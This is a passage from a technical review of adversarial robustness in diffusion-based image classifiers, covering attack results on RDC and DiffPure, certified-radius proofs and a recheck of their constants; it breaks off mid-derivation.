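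The reason is simplest at low noise. Suppose an attacker changes a photograph of a cat by δ, of length at most 0.5. The unaltered photograph belongs to the set for which the denoiser is ideal, so under the label "cat" the denoiser returns that photograph, and the squared error is at most 0.25. If the nearest truck was at distance d from the unaltered photograph, it is still at least d − 0.5 from the altered one, so the squared error under "truck" is at least (d − 0.5)². The error is therefore smaller under "cat", and the classification is correct, whenever d is greater than 1. Schott and colleagues used the same half-distance argument for handwritten digits. With the L∞ limit, d has to exceed about 3.5, or a typical difference of 16 brightness steps per pixel value. Unrelated photographs usually differ by more.

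However, the 100% is weak evidence of how well the method would classify new photographs, because the set includes the test images with their correct labels. If the set contained only the training images, the label for a new cat photograph would depend largely on whether it was closer, pixel by pixel, to the training cats than to the training trucks. The theorem does not imply that it would be.

The theorem shows that classifying images by comparing denoising errors is not inherently fragile. If a network had the lowest possible denoising loss around an image, small perturbations of that image would not fool it. Experiments are needed to determine how close a trained network comes to this ideal.

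### Attacking a trained network

The trained diffusion classifier (DC) classified 93.55% of clean test images correctly. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 76.95% with the L2 limit and 35.94% with the L∞ limit. Undefended classifiers usually score near zero in such tests, and this network had never trained on adversarial examples. But the L∞ attack caused it to mislabel more than 60% of the images it had classified correctly.

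The contrast with the score-based classifier, which had 0% accuracy under both limits, is surprising because both methods get their scores from a diffusion model. The difference may come from how they compute those scores. The score-based classifier follows a differential equation through many steps, each starting from the result of the previous one, so a small perturbation of the image can grow along the way. The diffusion classifier averages many separate denoising errors, each from a single pass through the network on an image with fresh noise that partly hides the perturbation.

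Chen and colleagues also trained a variant of the diffusion classifier with cross-entropy, the usual loss for discriminative classifiers, and its robust accuracy was 0%. Evidently, computing class scores from denoising errors does not make a classifier robust if the network has learned only to separate the classes.

The DC's remaining weakness probably comes from inputs unlike its training data. The network was trained to denoise real photographs with Gaussian noise added. At high noise levels, a perturbed photograph looks much like one of these. At σ = 0.01, though, the noise vector has a length of only about 0.55, too small to hide a perturbation of length 1.74. The network was not trained on such images, and an attacker can search for ones where its errors favour the wrong class.

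### Likelihood maximization

RDC tries to bring the input back to the kind of image that the network knows. It looks for an image x̂ near x with a higher likelihood, using the ELBO without a class label in place of the likelihood itself. Formally, it tries to minimize

E_{t,ε}[ w_t ‖h(x̂ + σ_t ε, σ_t) − x̂‖² ]

over x̂, on the condition that no pixel value of x̂ differs from that of x by more than a fixed amount η. The procedure is as follows:

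1. Start with x̂ = x.
2. Draw a noise level and a noise vector at random, add the noise to x̂, run the denoiser without a label, and compute the weighted error.
3. Compute the gradient of this error with respect to the pixels of x̂, combine it with the gradients from earlier rounds to smooth out the randomness, and move x̂ a small step in the direction that lowers the error.
4. If any pixel value is now more than η away from its original value, move it back to the limit.
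5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then pass x̂ to the diffusion classifier.

Likelihood maximization uses gradients to change pixels, as a gradient-based attack does, but its aim is to make the image more plausible rather than to make the classifier wrong. It does not use the correct label, so it helps only if the attack has made the image less plausible in general, as the "off-manifold" conjecture assumes. In the counterexample of Fetaya and colleagues, the likelihood rises as the attacker moves a point towards the wrong class, so likelihood maximization would push it further in that direction. An attacker who knows about the extra step can also look for an image that is misclassified but already likely, which leaves the procedure little to correct.

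DiffPure, a defence that Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, also uses a diffusion model to clean the input. It adds a moderate amount of noise to the image, removes it with the step-by-step generating process, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise masks the perturbation, but also some of the image's detail. Likelihood maximization instead changes the original image directly, within the limit η, and adds noise only to measure the error.

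The extra step raised accuracy under the L∞ attack from 35.94% to 75.67%, and under the L2 attack from 76.95% to 82.03%. But it lowered clean accuracy from 93.55% to 89.85%, presumably because the procedure sometimes removes details the classifier needs.

### Comparison with other defences

The most established defence is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. The best adversarially trained networks in the comparison were also trained on many images generated by a diffusion model. All figures below are percentages from Chen and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10.

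| Classifier | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training against L∞ attacks | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 |
| Adversarial training against L2 attacks | 95.90 | 53.32 | 84.77 |
| DiffPure | 90.97 | 53.52 | 72.65 |
| JEM | 92.90 | 8.20 | 26.37 |
| Score-based classifier | 95.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Likelihood maximization, then an ordinary classifier | 87.89 | 71.68 | 75.00 |
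| DC | 93.55 | 35.94 | 76.95 |
| RDC | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 |

Likelihood maximization accounts for most of the L∞ result. It gives 71.68% accuracy under that attack when placed in front of an ordinary classifier, which would have almost no robustness on its own. Replacing that classifier with the diffusion classifier adds four points under the L∞ attack and seven under the L2 attack. For small L2 perturbations, the diffusion classifier alone does slightly better than the ordinary classifier with likelihood maximization.

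RDC beats the best adversarially trained network by 4.77 points under the L∞ attack but loses to the one trained for L2 attacks by 2.74 points under the L2 attack. Chen and colleagues tested on 512 images, so each figure near 75% has a margin of error of almost four points either way, and these differences are not large by comparison. The results are good evidence that RDC is competitive with adversarial training on these attacks, at least if the attacks were equally effective against both, but weaker evidence that it is better.

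RDC's advantage is much clearer on attacks the other networks had not trained against. In the table, each of the two adversarially trained networks scores at least 15 points lower than the other under the attack it did not train against. Chen and colleagues also used StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly sideways instead of changing their brightness, so the picture looks a little warped. Those two networks kept about 3% and 5% accuracy under StAdv. RDC kept 89.45%, classifying only two fewer images correctly than with no attack.

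A slightly warped picture of a cat is still plausible, so a model of what cats look like should classify it correctly. But an attack that fails almost completely may not have been working properly. StAdv follows gradients, and if those gradients are of little use, accuracy will stay high even if the classifier is not robust.

JEM did better than the score-based classifier but was still weak. Adding adversarial training improves its robustness. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) does this with a related joint model of images and labels, which has 90.39% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and reported robustness 6.38 points above that of the leading adversarially trained networks in the comparison. But adversarial training gives up one attraction of the generative approach, that the defender need not know the attack in advance.

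### Were the attacks strong enough?

Most of the attacks in these experiments came from AutoAttack, a standard suite that combines several gradient-based attacks with one that needs only the classifier's outputs. Gradient-based attacks repeatedly change the image in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss. Against diffusion-based defences, they can fail through gradient masking, either because the gradient is impractical to compute exactly or because it varies so much with the random noise that successive steps cancel out.

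The plain diffusion classifier is relatively easy to attack. Its score is a sum of separate denoising errors, so an attacker can compute the gradient of each error separately and add them up, without keeping the whole calculation in memory. The fall in accuracy to 35.94% confirms that the attack found directions that lower it.

Likelihood maximization makes an exact attack harder because it already uses gradients to change the image, so the attack has to compute gradients of gradients through every round. Chen and colleagues therefore ran AutoAttack on the full RDC with approximate gradients. They computed exact gradients only for a version with a single round of likelihood maximization, which kept 69.53% accuracy under the L∞ limit. This is six points below the headline figure, but one round should also be a weaker defence than several, so the better gradients may not explain the whole difference.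 The result makes it unlikely that RDC's robustness comes only from the approximation, but it doesn't show how the full version would perform under an exact attack.

To test for randomness in the gradient, Chen and colleagues computed it several times for the same image with different noise. The gradients pointed in nearly the same direction, and were much more consistent than DiffPure's. This is plausible because the classifier averages over many noise levels, whereas DiffPure produces one random picture at the end of a long chain of steps. In a smaller experiment that sampled the noise repeatedly, 44 of 64 images (68.75%) kept their correct label. The margin of error is about eleven points, so this result is compatible with both the headline figure and a considerably lower one.

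Chen and colleagues conclude that masked gradients do not explain the robustness of their classifiers. The evidence for this is fairly good for the DC, but for RDC it depends on how well the approximate gradients substitute for the exact ones, and experience with DiffPure gives some reason for caution.

### How DiffPure's figures fell

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, compared successive attacks on DiffPure, all on CIFAR-10 with the L∞ limit of 8/255.

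| Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| BPDA, which approximates the gradient of the cleaning step | 81.40% |
| Original evaluation by Nie and colleagues, 2022 | 71.29% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2023 | 53.52% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 51.13% |
| Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024 | 45.83% |

The defence was essentially the same throughout. BPDA assumes that cleaning returns an image close to the original, and it made the defence look 36 points better than the strongest attack did. That attack ran for 200 steps, averaging the full gradient over 20 random runs at each step. Doubling the number of steps or runs made no difference, which suggests that its result is close to the best this kind of attack can achieve. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a similar estimate of 46.84% from an earlier study that also used full gradients.

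Chen and colleagues had also used full gradients against DiffPure, but Li, Sun and colleagues judge that the attack used too few steps or averaged over too few random runs. Someone who worked on RDC also co-wrote *ADBM*, so this isn't a hostile assessment. DiffPure's L∞ figure in the table of defences is about eight points too high, so RDC's lead over DiffPure is larger by the same amount, provided that RDC's own figure holds.

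More recent papers raise the same concern about the standard test. According to *AMRM-Pure* (2026), several studies show that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion-based defences because it cannot use their gradients properly. In an extreme case described in *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on a diffusion-based cleaning method left accuracy slightly higher than it had been without an attack, and its perturbations had about as much effect as random noise. A later attack that used gradients through the whole defence succeeded, but it took two days on two A100 GPUs, even though the defence used only nine diffusion steps.

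These warnings apply less directly to diffusion classifiers, which have no long chain of random steps. But they do show how much attacks that use an approximate gradient can overestimate robustness, and RDC's 75.67% was measured with such an attack.

### Later tests of diffusion classifiers

No independent group appears to have attacked RDC with full knowledge of the model and exact gradients. Li, Sun and colleagues discuss RDC but do not test it, and object mainly to its running time. The amount of computation required may well be why no one has run such an attack. Their attack on DiffPure took 400,000 network evaluations per image. The same attack on a diffusion classifier with ten classes and a thousand noise levels would take 40 million, before counting likelihood maximization. Chen and colleagues had a modified network that scores all classes in one pass, which would reduce this about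 tenfold, and the steadier gradients might allow fewer random runs, but the experiment would still require a great deal of computation.

*CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an average robustness of 86.39% on CIFAR-10 for its own method, 4.01 points above the previous best. The previous best was therefore 82.38%, which is exactly RDC's average over the L∞, L2 and StAdv attacks in the original RDC paper. New attacks would be unlikely to give the same average to two decimal places, so the figure appears to be taken from that paper and should not count as a replication.

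Zhang and colleagues tested the general idea on artificial data. They generated 2,000 points whose labels depended on only some of the underlying factors, and compared a discriminative model with one that picks the class with the highest p(x|y). The discriminative model was the most accurate without an attack, but its accuracy fell to zero as the attacker was allowed larger changes. The generative model had the lowest clean accuracy but lost little of it under attack. On average, the attack reduced the probability of the correct class by 0.81 for the discriminative model and 0.27 for the generative one. This supports the case for generative classifiers but is weak evidence about how they perform on photographs.

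*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) uses Stable Diffusion 2.0, a publicly available text-to-image model, to classify 1,024 CIFAR-10 photographs by their denoising errors. Accuracy was 89.44% on clean images. Under AutoAttack, it fell to 79.52% with an L∞ limit of 0.05, which is about 13 brightness steps, and to 81.18% with an L2 limit of 0.05.

Those figures do not confirm Chen and colleagues' results, because the attack targeted ResNet50, an ordinary network, and the diffusion classifier then labeled the resulting images. This is a transfer attack, which is generally much weaker than one aimed at the classifier under test. The paper reporting the figures nevertheless calls some of these attacks white-box, a term for attacks that use full knowledge of the model being tested.

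A transfer attack can still show that a classifier is weak. Images made with PGD, a simpler gradient-based method, under the same L∞ limit reduced the diffusion classifier's accuracy to 42.30%. An attacker who knows the classifier could use the same images, so its robust accuracy at this limit cannot be higher than 42.30%. PGD did more damage than AutoAttack, the stronger suite, probably because some of AutoAttack's attacks look for the smallest change that fools the original network. Such a change may not fool another network, whereas PGD keeps increasing the loss until it runs out of steps.

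The result does not contradict the 75.67% for RDC, because the attacker could change each pixel value by 60% more, the diffusion model was different, and the classifier did not use likelihood maximization. It is more consistent with the results for plain DC, which Chen and colleagues had also found to be weak against L∞ attacks.

*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* then fine-tunes the diffusion model on attacked images with their correct labels, which raises accuracy on the PGD images from 42.30% to 70.02%. The best results come after 200 training steps. After 3,000 steps, accuracy on the L∞ AutoAttack images is lower than before fine-tuning. So diffusion classifiers can benefit from a form of adversarial training, at least against transferred examples of the kind used in that training.

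Other attacks do not keep to L2 or L∞ limits. *TARO* (2026) tests defences with DiffBreak, a 2025 attack that makes smooth, large-scale changes which stay close to natural image statistics. Denoisers tend to leave such changes in place. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the accuracy of both DiffPure and a single denoising pass to 0%, while the paper's new cleaning method, which adjusts the image by optimization, kept about 90%. The experiment did not include a diffusion classifier. Likelihood maximization also uses optimization, which might help, but a likelihood may not penalize smooth changes that leave an image looking natural.

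Adversarial training has remained the standard approach. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), all the competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking based mainly on AutoAttack, rely on it. The paper treats diffusion classifiers as a separate line of research. Another alternative is to train a small classifier on a diffusion model's internal features, as *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) does without adversarial training. The 2026 paper considers one such method less robust than adversarial training and heavily dependent on randomness during classification.

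No stronger attack has therefore lowered RDC's 75.67%, but no thorough independent attack has tested it either. Chen and colleagues acknowledged the problem in the first version of their certification paper, *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024). They wrote that diffusion classifiers lacked a rigorous theoretical analysis, so it was unclear whether a stronger adaptive attack, meaning one designed for this particular defence, would eventually break them.

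## 2024: a guarantee from the smoothness of the diffusion classifier itself

Only a proof can rule out a stronger attack, and in February 2024 Chen and colleagues gave one for the plain diffusion classifier, without voting on noisy copies. Their Theorem 3.1 limits how fast the class probabilities can change as the image changes, so when one class leads, the label cannot change within some distance of the image. The proof works for almost any denoising network, but the distances it guarantees are very small.

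### Why the scores are smooth

Let D be the number of pixel values, and let

m_{y,t}(x) = E_ε ‖h(x + σ_t ε, σ_t, y) − x‖² / D

be the average squared error per pixel value under label y at noise level σ_t. The score of class y is then f_y(x) = −(1/T) Σ_t w_t m_{y,t}(x), an average over T noise levels, and the softmax of the scores gives the class probabilities.

To limit how fast a score can change, we need an upper limit on its gradient. Nobody has a useful limit on the gradient of a network as large as h, but the score depends on h only through an average over Gaussian noise, and averaging smooths even a very jagged function.

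A function g(z) that is 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z has an infinite slope at the jump. But the average of g(x + σε) over the noise ε is Φ(x/σ), whose slope never exceeds 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.40/σ.

The general argument starts by writing the average as an integral,

E[g(x + σε)] = ∫ g(z) p(z|x) dz,

where p(z|x) is the Gaussian density centred on x. The image x now appears only in the density, so we can differentiate the density and leave g alone. The result is

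∇E[g(x + σε)] = (1/σ) E[ε g(x + σε)].

This identity is Stein's lemma. It does not require g to be differentiable, so it applies even though a network may have kinks. *GREAT Score* (2023), a paper on measuring robustness with generative models, uses the lemma in the same way to bound the slope of a smoothed classifier.

If g stays between 0 and 1, the norm of this gradient is at most 0.40/σ for an image of any size. The gradient's component in any direction u is (1/σ) E[s g], where s is the part of the noise that points along u and has a standard normal distribution. This expectation is at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, which it reaches when g is 1 wherever s is positive and 0 elsewhere.

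### The theorem and its radius

To apply this to the diffusion classifier, Chen and colleagues assume that all pixel values and the denoiser's outputs lie between 0 and 1. Clipping the output guarantees the second condition and does little harm, since moving an out-of-range value to the nearest limit can only bring it closer to the clean image. Every m_{y,t} then lies between 0 and 1. They also make standard technical assumptions about smoothness and finite averages.

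There is one complication. The image x appears twice in the denoising error, once inside the noisy input and once as the target that the output should match. Changing x therefore affects the error in two ways, and the gradient has a term for each. Chen and colleagues bound the gradient of m_{y,t} by

(1/σ_t) (√(2/π) + 2/√D),

where the first term comes from the noisy input and the second from the target. Taking the weighted average over noise levels gives a limit on the gradient of every score,

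G = S (√(2/π) + 2/√D), with S = (1/T) Σ_t w_t/σ_t.

The softmax contributes another factor, which the paper takes to be 1/(2√2). By Theorem 3.1, a perturbation δ changes the probability of any class by at most L‖δ‖, where L = G/(2√2).

Let pA be the probability of the top class and pB that of the runner-up. Per unit of distance, an attacker can lower pA by at most L and raise pB by at most L, so the lead shrinks by at most 2L. The label therefore cannot change within the radius

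R = (pA − pB)/(2L) = √2 (pA − pB) / [S (√(2/π) + 2/√D)].

For CIFAR-10, where D = 3,072, this comes to about 1.70 (pA − pB)/S.

In this formula, pA and pB are the classifier's exact probabilities, which depend on expectations over the noise, so in practice one has to estimate them by sampling. The Clopper–Pearson method works for vote counts, but these estimates are averages of continuous quantities, so Chen and colleagues suggest Bernstein's inequality, which gives a tighter estimate when the sampled values vary little.

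Chen and colleagues describe the Lipschitz constant as O(1), meaning it does not grow with the number of pixel values. The term 2/√D shrinks as images get larger. But the constant depends on S, which can be very large if the classifier uses low noise levels. At equal weight, a noise level of 0.01 adds a hundred times as much to S as a noise level of 1.

The independence from D also comes partly from averaging the squared errors over the pixels. If we summed them instead, both G and the differences between scores would be D times larger. A small Lipschitz constant therefore gives a large certified radius only if the lead is large relative to it. Fetaya and colleagues calculated that the label accounts for only a small part of an image's log-likelihood. If that part grows more slowly than the number of pixels, the lead per pixel value shrinks as images get larger, and so does the certified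 radius, even though the Lipschitz constant does not grow.

### Checking the constants

Reworking the proof by hand turns up three discrepancies. The corrections below are an independent check and do not come from the paper.

The Gaussian constant √(2/π), about 0.80, is twice as large as necessary. Chen and colleagues took it from *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman et al., 2019), which proves it by integrating |s| over the whole line. The whole integral would be needed for a function that ranges from −1 to 1, but half is enough for a function between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues derive the smaller value, 1/√(2π), in their appendix but use the larger one in the theorem.

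The softmax factor 1/(2√2), about 0.35, is too small and should be 1/2. The probability p_y rises by p_y(1 − p_y) per unit of its own score and falls by p_y p_i per unit of the score of each other class i. All K scores can change at once, each at a rate of up to G, so we have to add the magnitudes of these sensitivities, which gives 2p_y(1 − p_y), or at most 1/2. Chen and colleagues instead use the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, suppose two classes are equally likely, and moving the image in some direction raises one score at rate G and lowers the other at the same rate. The difference between the scores grows at rate 2G, and the softmax turns a quarter of that into a change in probability, so the probability changes at rate G/2.

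The target term in the paper's lemma has an extra factor of 1/σ_t. With the noisy image held fixed, the derivative of ‖h − x‖² with respect to x is 2(x − h), which does not involve the noise level. For example, a denoiser that always returns the same picture c has error ‖c − x‖² at every noise level, so the gradient is 2(x − c), but the lemma gives 2(c − x)/σ_t. The difference in sign does not affect the gradient's length, but the factor 1/σ_t makes the stated bound too large when σ_t is below 1 and too small when it is above 1.

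| Part of the bound, for CIFAR-10 | As stated | Reworked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy-input term at level σ_t | 0.798/σ_t | 0.399/σ_t |
| Target term at level σ_t | 0.036/σ_t | 0.036 |
| Softmax factor | 0.354 | 0.500 |

At low noise, the unnecessary factor of 2 more than offsets the softmax error. The Lipschitz constant should be about 0.20 S, not the stated 0.29 S, so the theorem holds and the radius could be almost 50% larger.

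At high noise, the target term can reverse this. Whether the theorem holds depends on the weighted harmonic mean of the noise levels,

σ_h = Σ_t w_t / Σ_t (w_t/σ_t),

a kind of average in which small values count most. For CIFAR-10, the stated Lipschitz constant is large enough as long as σ_h is no more than about 5.3. Weights that favour low noise easily meet this condition, but a classifier that uses only high noise levels might not.

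The softmax error does not affect the radii that Chen and colleagues measured, because they skipped the softmax in their experiments and compared the scores directly, using R = (f_A − f_B)/(2G). For this formula, the limit on σ_h is about 12. When σ_h is well below that limit, the reported radii are conservative, and the correct constants would roughly double them.

Comparing scores is also better in principle than comparing probabilities, because with a valid softmax factor, the radius from the probabilities is never larger than the radius from the scores. Chen and colleagues remark that multiplying all scores by a constant leaves the certified radius from the scores unchanged, because the lead and the Lipschitz constant L grow together. The radius from the probabilities goes to zero as the multiplier increases, because L keeps growing while the lead in probability cannot exceed 1.

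### How small the radii are

With the usual weights, the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.0002. Chen and colleagues increased it by moving weight away from the low noise levels.

| Weights | Average certified radius | Equivalent change to a single pixel value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual weights | 0.0002 | 0.05 brightness steps |
| Equal weights | 0.009 | 2.3 brightness steps |
| Weight shifted to high noise, zero for σ_t ≤ 0.5 | 0.156 | 40 brightness steps |

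Most image files store brightness in whole steps, and a one-step change to one pixel value has an L2 norm of 1/255, or about 0.004. A radius of 0.0002 therefore does not cover the smallest change that can be made to such a file. A radius of 0.156 would cover a one-step change to about half of an image's 3,072 pixel values.

The paper's main text gives only the 0.156 figure, and the two smaller ones are in an appendix. The choice of weights matters because it changes the classifier as well as the proof. The diffusion classifier that kept 76.95% accuracy under attacks of norm 0.5 was not the version without low noise levels. Chen and colleagues point out that a larger certified radius does not imply a larger true one, and that the true radius could well shrink when the classifier uses only very noisy images. They report the average radius for the version without low noise levels but not its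 accuracy, so we cannot tell how many correctly labelled images it protects.

To see what determines these numbers, we can rewrite the radius from the scores. Let Δ be the weighted average amount by which the runner-up's error per pixel value exceeds the top class's. For CIFAR-10, the stated bound gives

R ≈ 0.60 σ_h Δ.

Both factors are small with the usual weights. Three equally weighted noise levels of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 have a harmonic mean of 0.027. Dropping the two lower levels raises it 37-fold, to 1. The lead Δ is small because two labels usually produce very similar reconstructions. In the earlier invented example of "cat" and "truck", Δ is 0.0003, so the radius would be 0.00018 even with σ_h = 1.

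The same formula casts some doubt on the 0.156 radius. Reaching it with a harmonic mean σ_h below 12 would require an average lead of more than 0.02 per pixel value, which seems a lot for two labels applied to the same very noisy photograph. So σ_h may be above 12, where the stated bound is no longer valid. For example, equally weighted noise levels spaced evenly from 0.5 to 80 have a harmonic mean of about 16, and the formula would then overstate the provable radius by about 16%. The labels may well be stable at these distances anyway, but the proof would not guarantee it. Chen and colleagues do not list the noise levels they kept, so we can't be sure whether σ_h is above 12.

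They also calculate a ceiling of about 0.39 by setting pA = 1 and pB = 0 in the formula for probabilities. Working backwards from this gives S ≈ 4.35. The ceiling depends on the weights and the noise levels, and doubling every weight halves it. A classifier that averages its errors cannot reach it. If the weights average to 1, the top class out of ten can have a probability of at most 23%, and the runner-up has at least 8.5%. The gap between them is then at most 0.15, which reduces a ceiling of 0.39 to less than 0.06.

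Choosing the noise levels involves much the same trade-off as choosing σ in randomized smoothing. Chen and colleagues think the diffusion classifier has an advantage here, because it can use clean-looking and very noisy versions of an image together and balance them through the weights. Low noise levels help the classifier pick up detail, but they reduce the certified radius, because each one adds w_t/σ_t to the sum that limits it.

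### What the worst case assumes

A global Lipschitz constant has to hold for the worst possible image, direction and denoiser. The proof allows the error per pixel value to jump from 0 to 1 across a plane through the image. No reasonable denoiser comes close to an error of 1, which would mean that every pixel value was wrong by the full range, with black and white swapped.

A second lemma from Salman and colleagues suggests how much this weakens the guarantee. If the average of g over the noise is p, the slope of the smoothed function at that point is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. This limit is 0.40/σ for p = 0.5 and 0.027/σ for an average error of 0.01. The second value is 15 times smaller than the first and 30 times smaller than the bound in Theorem 3.1. But it applies only at an image where the average error is 0.01. As the attacker moves away from that image,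 the error may grow, which would raise the limit.

The proof also adds up the steepest possible changes at all noise levels, as if one direction were the worst at every level. It then assumes that this direction raises the error for "cat" as fast as possible while lowering the error for "truck" equally fast. But the same network processes the same noisy image under both labels, so a perturbation probably changes both errors in similar ways, and much of the effect cancels when we compare them. Finally, the proof assumes that the slope stays at its maximum along the whole path from the original image to the attacked one.

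Measurements suggest that the real classifier changes much more slowly than the ceiling of 0.39 implies. Chen and colleagues measured the length of its gradient on clean and noisy CIFAR-10 images, and used a search algorithm to look for points where the gradient was largest. All the values were below 0.02. A ceiling of 0.39 corresponds to L = 1/(2 × 0.39), or about 1.28, which is 64 times 0.02. If 0.02 were a valid Lipschitz constant, the ceiling would be 25.

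Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the true constant on this dataset is below 0.02. This does not prove it, because the search could have missed a point where the gradient is larger. A certificate needs an upper bound on the gradient's size everywhere within the radius, but measuring it at any number of points gives only a lower bound on its maximum.

A small gradient is also weak evidence of robustness. When the classifier averages its errors, all the probabilities are nearly equal, so they cannot change much whether or not the classifier is robust. In the invented example with the labels "cat" and "truck", the lead is 0.00015. Even if the slope never exceeded 0.02, the guaranteed radius would be only 0.00015/0.04, or about 0.004.

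### Linear and non-linear bounds

Theorem 3.1 gives a linear bound, in which the radius is proportional to the lead. Randomized smoothing has a linear bound too. For a smoothed classifier with the smaller Gaussian constant, it is

R = σ√(π/2) (pA − pB),

which can never exceed 1.25σ because the lead cannot exceed 1. The usual smoothing certificate, which uses Φ⁻¹(pA) and Φ⁻¹(pB) instead, is non-linear and has no such ceiling. The table compares them for σ = 1 and pB = 1 − pA.

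| pA | Linear radius | Non-linear radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 1.23 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 1.25 | 3.09 |
| 0.9999 | 1.25 | 3.72 |

Both bounds start from the same fact about Gaussian noise, but the linear bound uses the steepest possible slope, 0.40/σ, throughout. The slope can be that steep only where pA is near one half. At pA = 0.99 it is at most 0.027/σ, so an attacker has to move the input a long way before pA starts to fall quickly. The non-linear bound uses the maximum slope for each value of pA along the path.

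Salman and colleagues note that their two lemmas give the same guarantee when the gap between pA and pB is small. This is not quite right with the Gaussian constant they state, √(2/π), because the linear radius would be half the non-linear one even when pA and pB are both close to one half. The two radii agree there only if the constant is 1/√(2π), which is further evidence that the stated constant is twice as large as it should be.

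Chen and colleagues also consider whether the two kinds of smoothness could reinforce each other. The worst case for randomized smoothing is a base classifier that jumps from 0 to 1. A classifier with Lipschitz constant L can at worst rise in a straight line with slope L, so its smoothed version should change more slowly and have a larger certified radius. They say there is no analytical formula for the improvement and suggest calculating it numerically.

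In fact, a formula follows from Stein's lemma, which in one dimension turns E[s g(s)] into the average slope E[g′(s)]. This average is largest when the rising part of g is centred on the image, where the noise is most concentrated. For σ = 1, the slope of the smoothed classifier is therefore at most

L (2Φ(1/(2L)) − 1).

With L = 1, this is 0.383 instead of 0.399, a 4% improvement. With L = 0.5, it is 0.341, a 14% improvement. The gain is large only when the base classifier is already so smooth that it needs little further smoothing.

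This argument also applies only if randomized smoothing averages the base classifier's probabilities. The usual procedure counts votes, and a vote jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary however smoothly the probabilities change. Chen and colleagues suggest that the smoothness of diffusion classifiers might make their voting certificates tighter than the standard formula indicates, but this calculation does not support that.

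The non-linear bound does not apply directly to the plain diffusion classifier, because it requires the average of a fixed function under a single level of Gaussian noise. The diffusion classifier combines many noise levels, compares each output with the image itself, and then applies a softmax. Each denoising error on its own is close to the required form, so a bound that adapts to the size of the errors may be possible, but Chen and colleagues leave this to future work. To get the non-linear certificate in 2024, they instead used a diffusion classifier as the base classifier in randomized smoothing, so it had to label images that were already noisy.

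## 2024: classifying images that already carry noise

In randomized smoothing, the base classifier votes on noisy copies of the image x₀. Chen and colleagues write their noise level as σ_τ, where τ is the matching step of the diffusion model:

x_τ = x₀ + σ_τ ε.

Noised diffusion classifiers (NDCs) score each class y as before, by a lower bound on a log-likelihood, but the likelihood is now p(x_τ|y), the density of noisy images of class y. The Exact Posterior variant, EPNDC, uses the bound as derived, while the Approximated Posterior variant, APNDC, simplifies it and turns out to be more accurate.

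### What goes wrong with the 2023 classifier

The 2023 classifier treats every input image as clean. Given an image x_τ that already has noise of level σ_τ, it would add noise of level σ_t and run the denoiser for level σ_t, although the total noise level is √(σ_τ² + σ_t²). With σ_τ = 0.25 and σ_t = 0.1, the total is 0.27, almost three times the level the denoiser is run for.

It would also compare the denoiser's output with x_τ, which still contains noise. A denoiser that recovered x₀ perfectly would then score worse than one that left some of the noise in. Both problems are most serious at low noise levels, which usually have the largest weights. At σ_t = 2, the true noise level is 2.016, so the mismatch hardly matters.

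### Deriving the exact variant

The derivation is the same as for the clean-image ELBO, except that the generating paths end at x_τ instead of x₀. It therefore does not use noise levels below σ_τ.

What remains is a comparison, at each step t from τ + 1 upwards, between two Gaussian distributions for x_t. One describes where x_t would lie if we knew both x_τ and the noisier image x_{t+1}. Its mean is

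A_t = [(σ²_{t+1} − σ²_t) x_τ + (σ²_t − σ²_τ) x_{t+1}] / (σ²_{t+1} − σ²_τ).

The other is the model's own step down from x_{t+1}, with mean

B_t = [(σ²_{t+1} − σ²_t) h(x_{t+1}, σ_{t+1}, y) + σ²_t x_{t+1}] / σ²_{t+1}.

Only B_t depends on the label. For example, take σ_τ = 0.5 and the step from noise level 1.0 to 0.9. A_t is then 25% x_τ and 75% x_{t+1}, while B_t is 19% the denoiser's estimate and 81% x_{t+1}. Chen and colleagues write the bound as

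log p(x_τ|y) ≥ −Σ_t w_t^(τ) E‖A_t − B_t‖² + C, with w_t^(τ) = (σ²_{t+1} − σ²_τ) / [2(σ²_t − σ²_τ)(σ²_{t+1} − σ²_t)].

When τ = 0, this reduces to the ELBO for clean images. EPNDC then labels a noisy image as follows:

1. Choose a noise level σ_{t+1} above σ_τ and add noise of variance σ²_{t+1} − σ²_τ to x_τ, which brings the total up to that level.
2. Run the denoiser on the result with label y.
3. Compute A_t and B_t, and multiply the squared distance between them by the weight.
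4. Repeat this for the other noise levels and add up the results.
5. Do the same for every label and return the one with the smallest total.

The paper's pseudocode for both variants leaves out the minus sign in front of the sum, so a classifier implemented exactly as written would pick the label that fits worst.

One of the derivation's two small flaws is that the constant C absorbs log p(x_τ|x_{τ+1}, y), the model's last step down to x_τ, even though this term depends on the label. With small steps, the omission matters little because it skips only one step of the sum.

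The weight w_t^(τ) is also too large for the model that the paper defines. The standard formula for comparing two Gaussians divides the squared distance between their means by twice the variance of the model's step, but w_t^(τ) uses the variance of the other distribution. These variances are equal for clean images but differ here, so the weight is about twice as large as it should be at the step next to σ_τ, 8% too large in the example above, and almost exactly right at high noise.

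### What EPNDC compares

Some algebra, which does not appear in the paper, puts EPNDC in a simpler form. Subtracting B_t from A_t gives

A_t − B_t = [(σ²_{t+1} − σ²_t) / σ²_{t+1}] (z − h(x_{t+1}, σ_{t+1}, y)),

where

z = (σ²_{t+1} x_τ − σ²_τ x_{t+1}) / (σ²_{t+1} − σ²_τ).

With the corrected weight, the penalty for each step is

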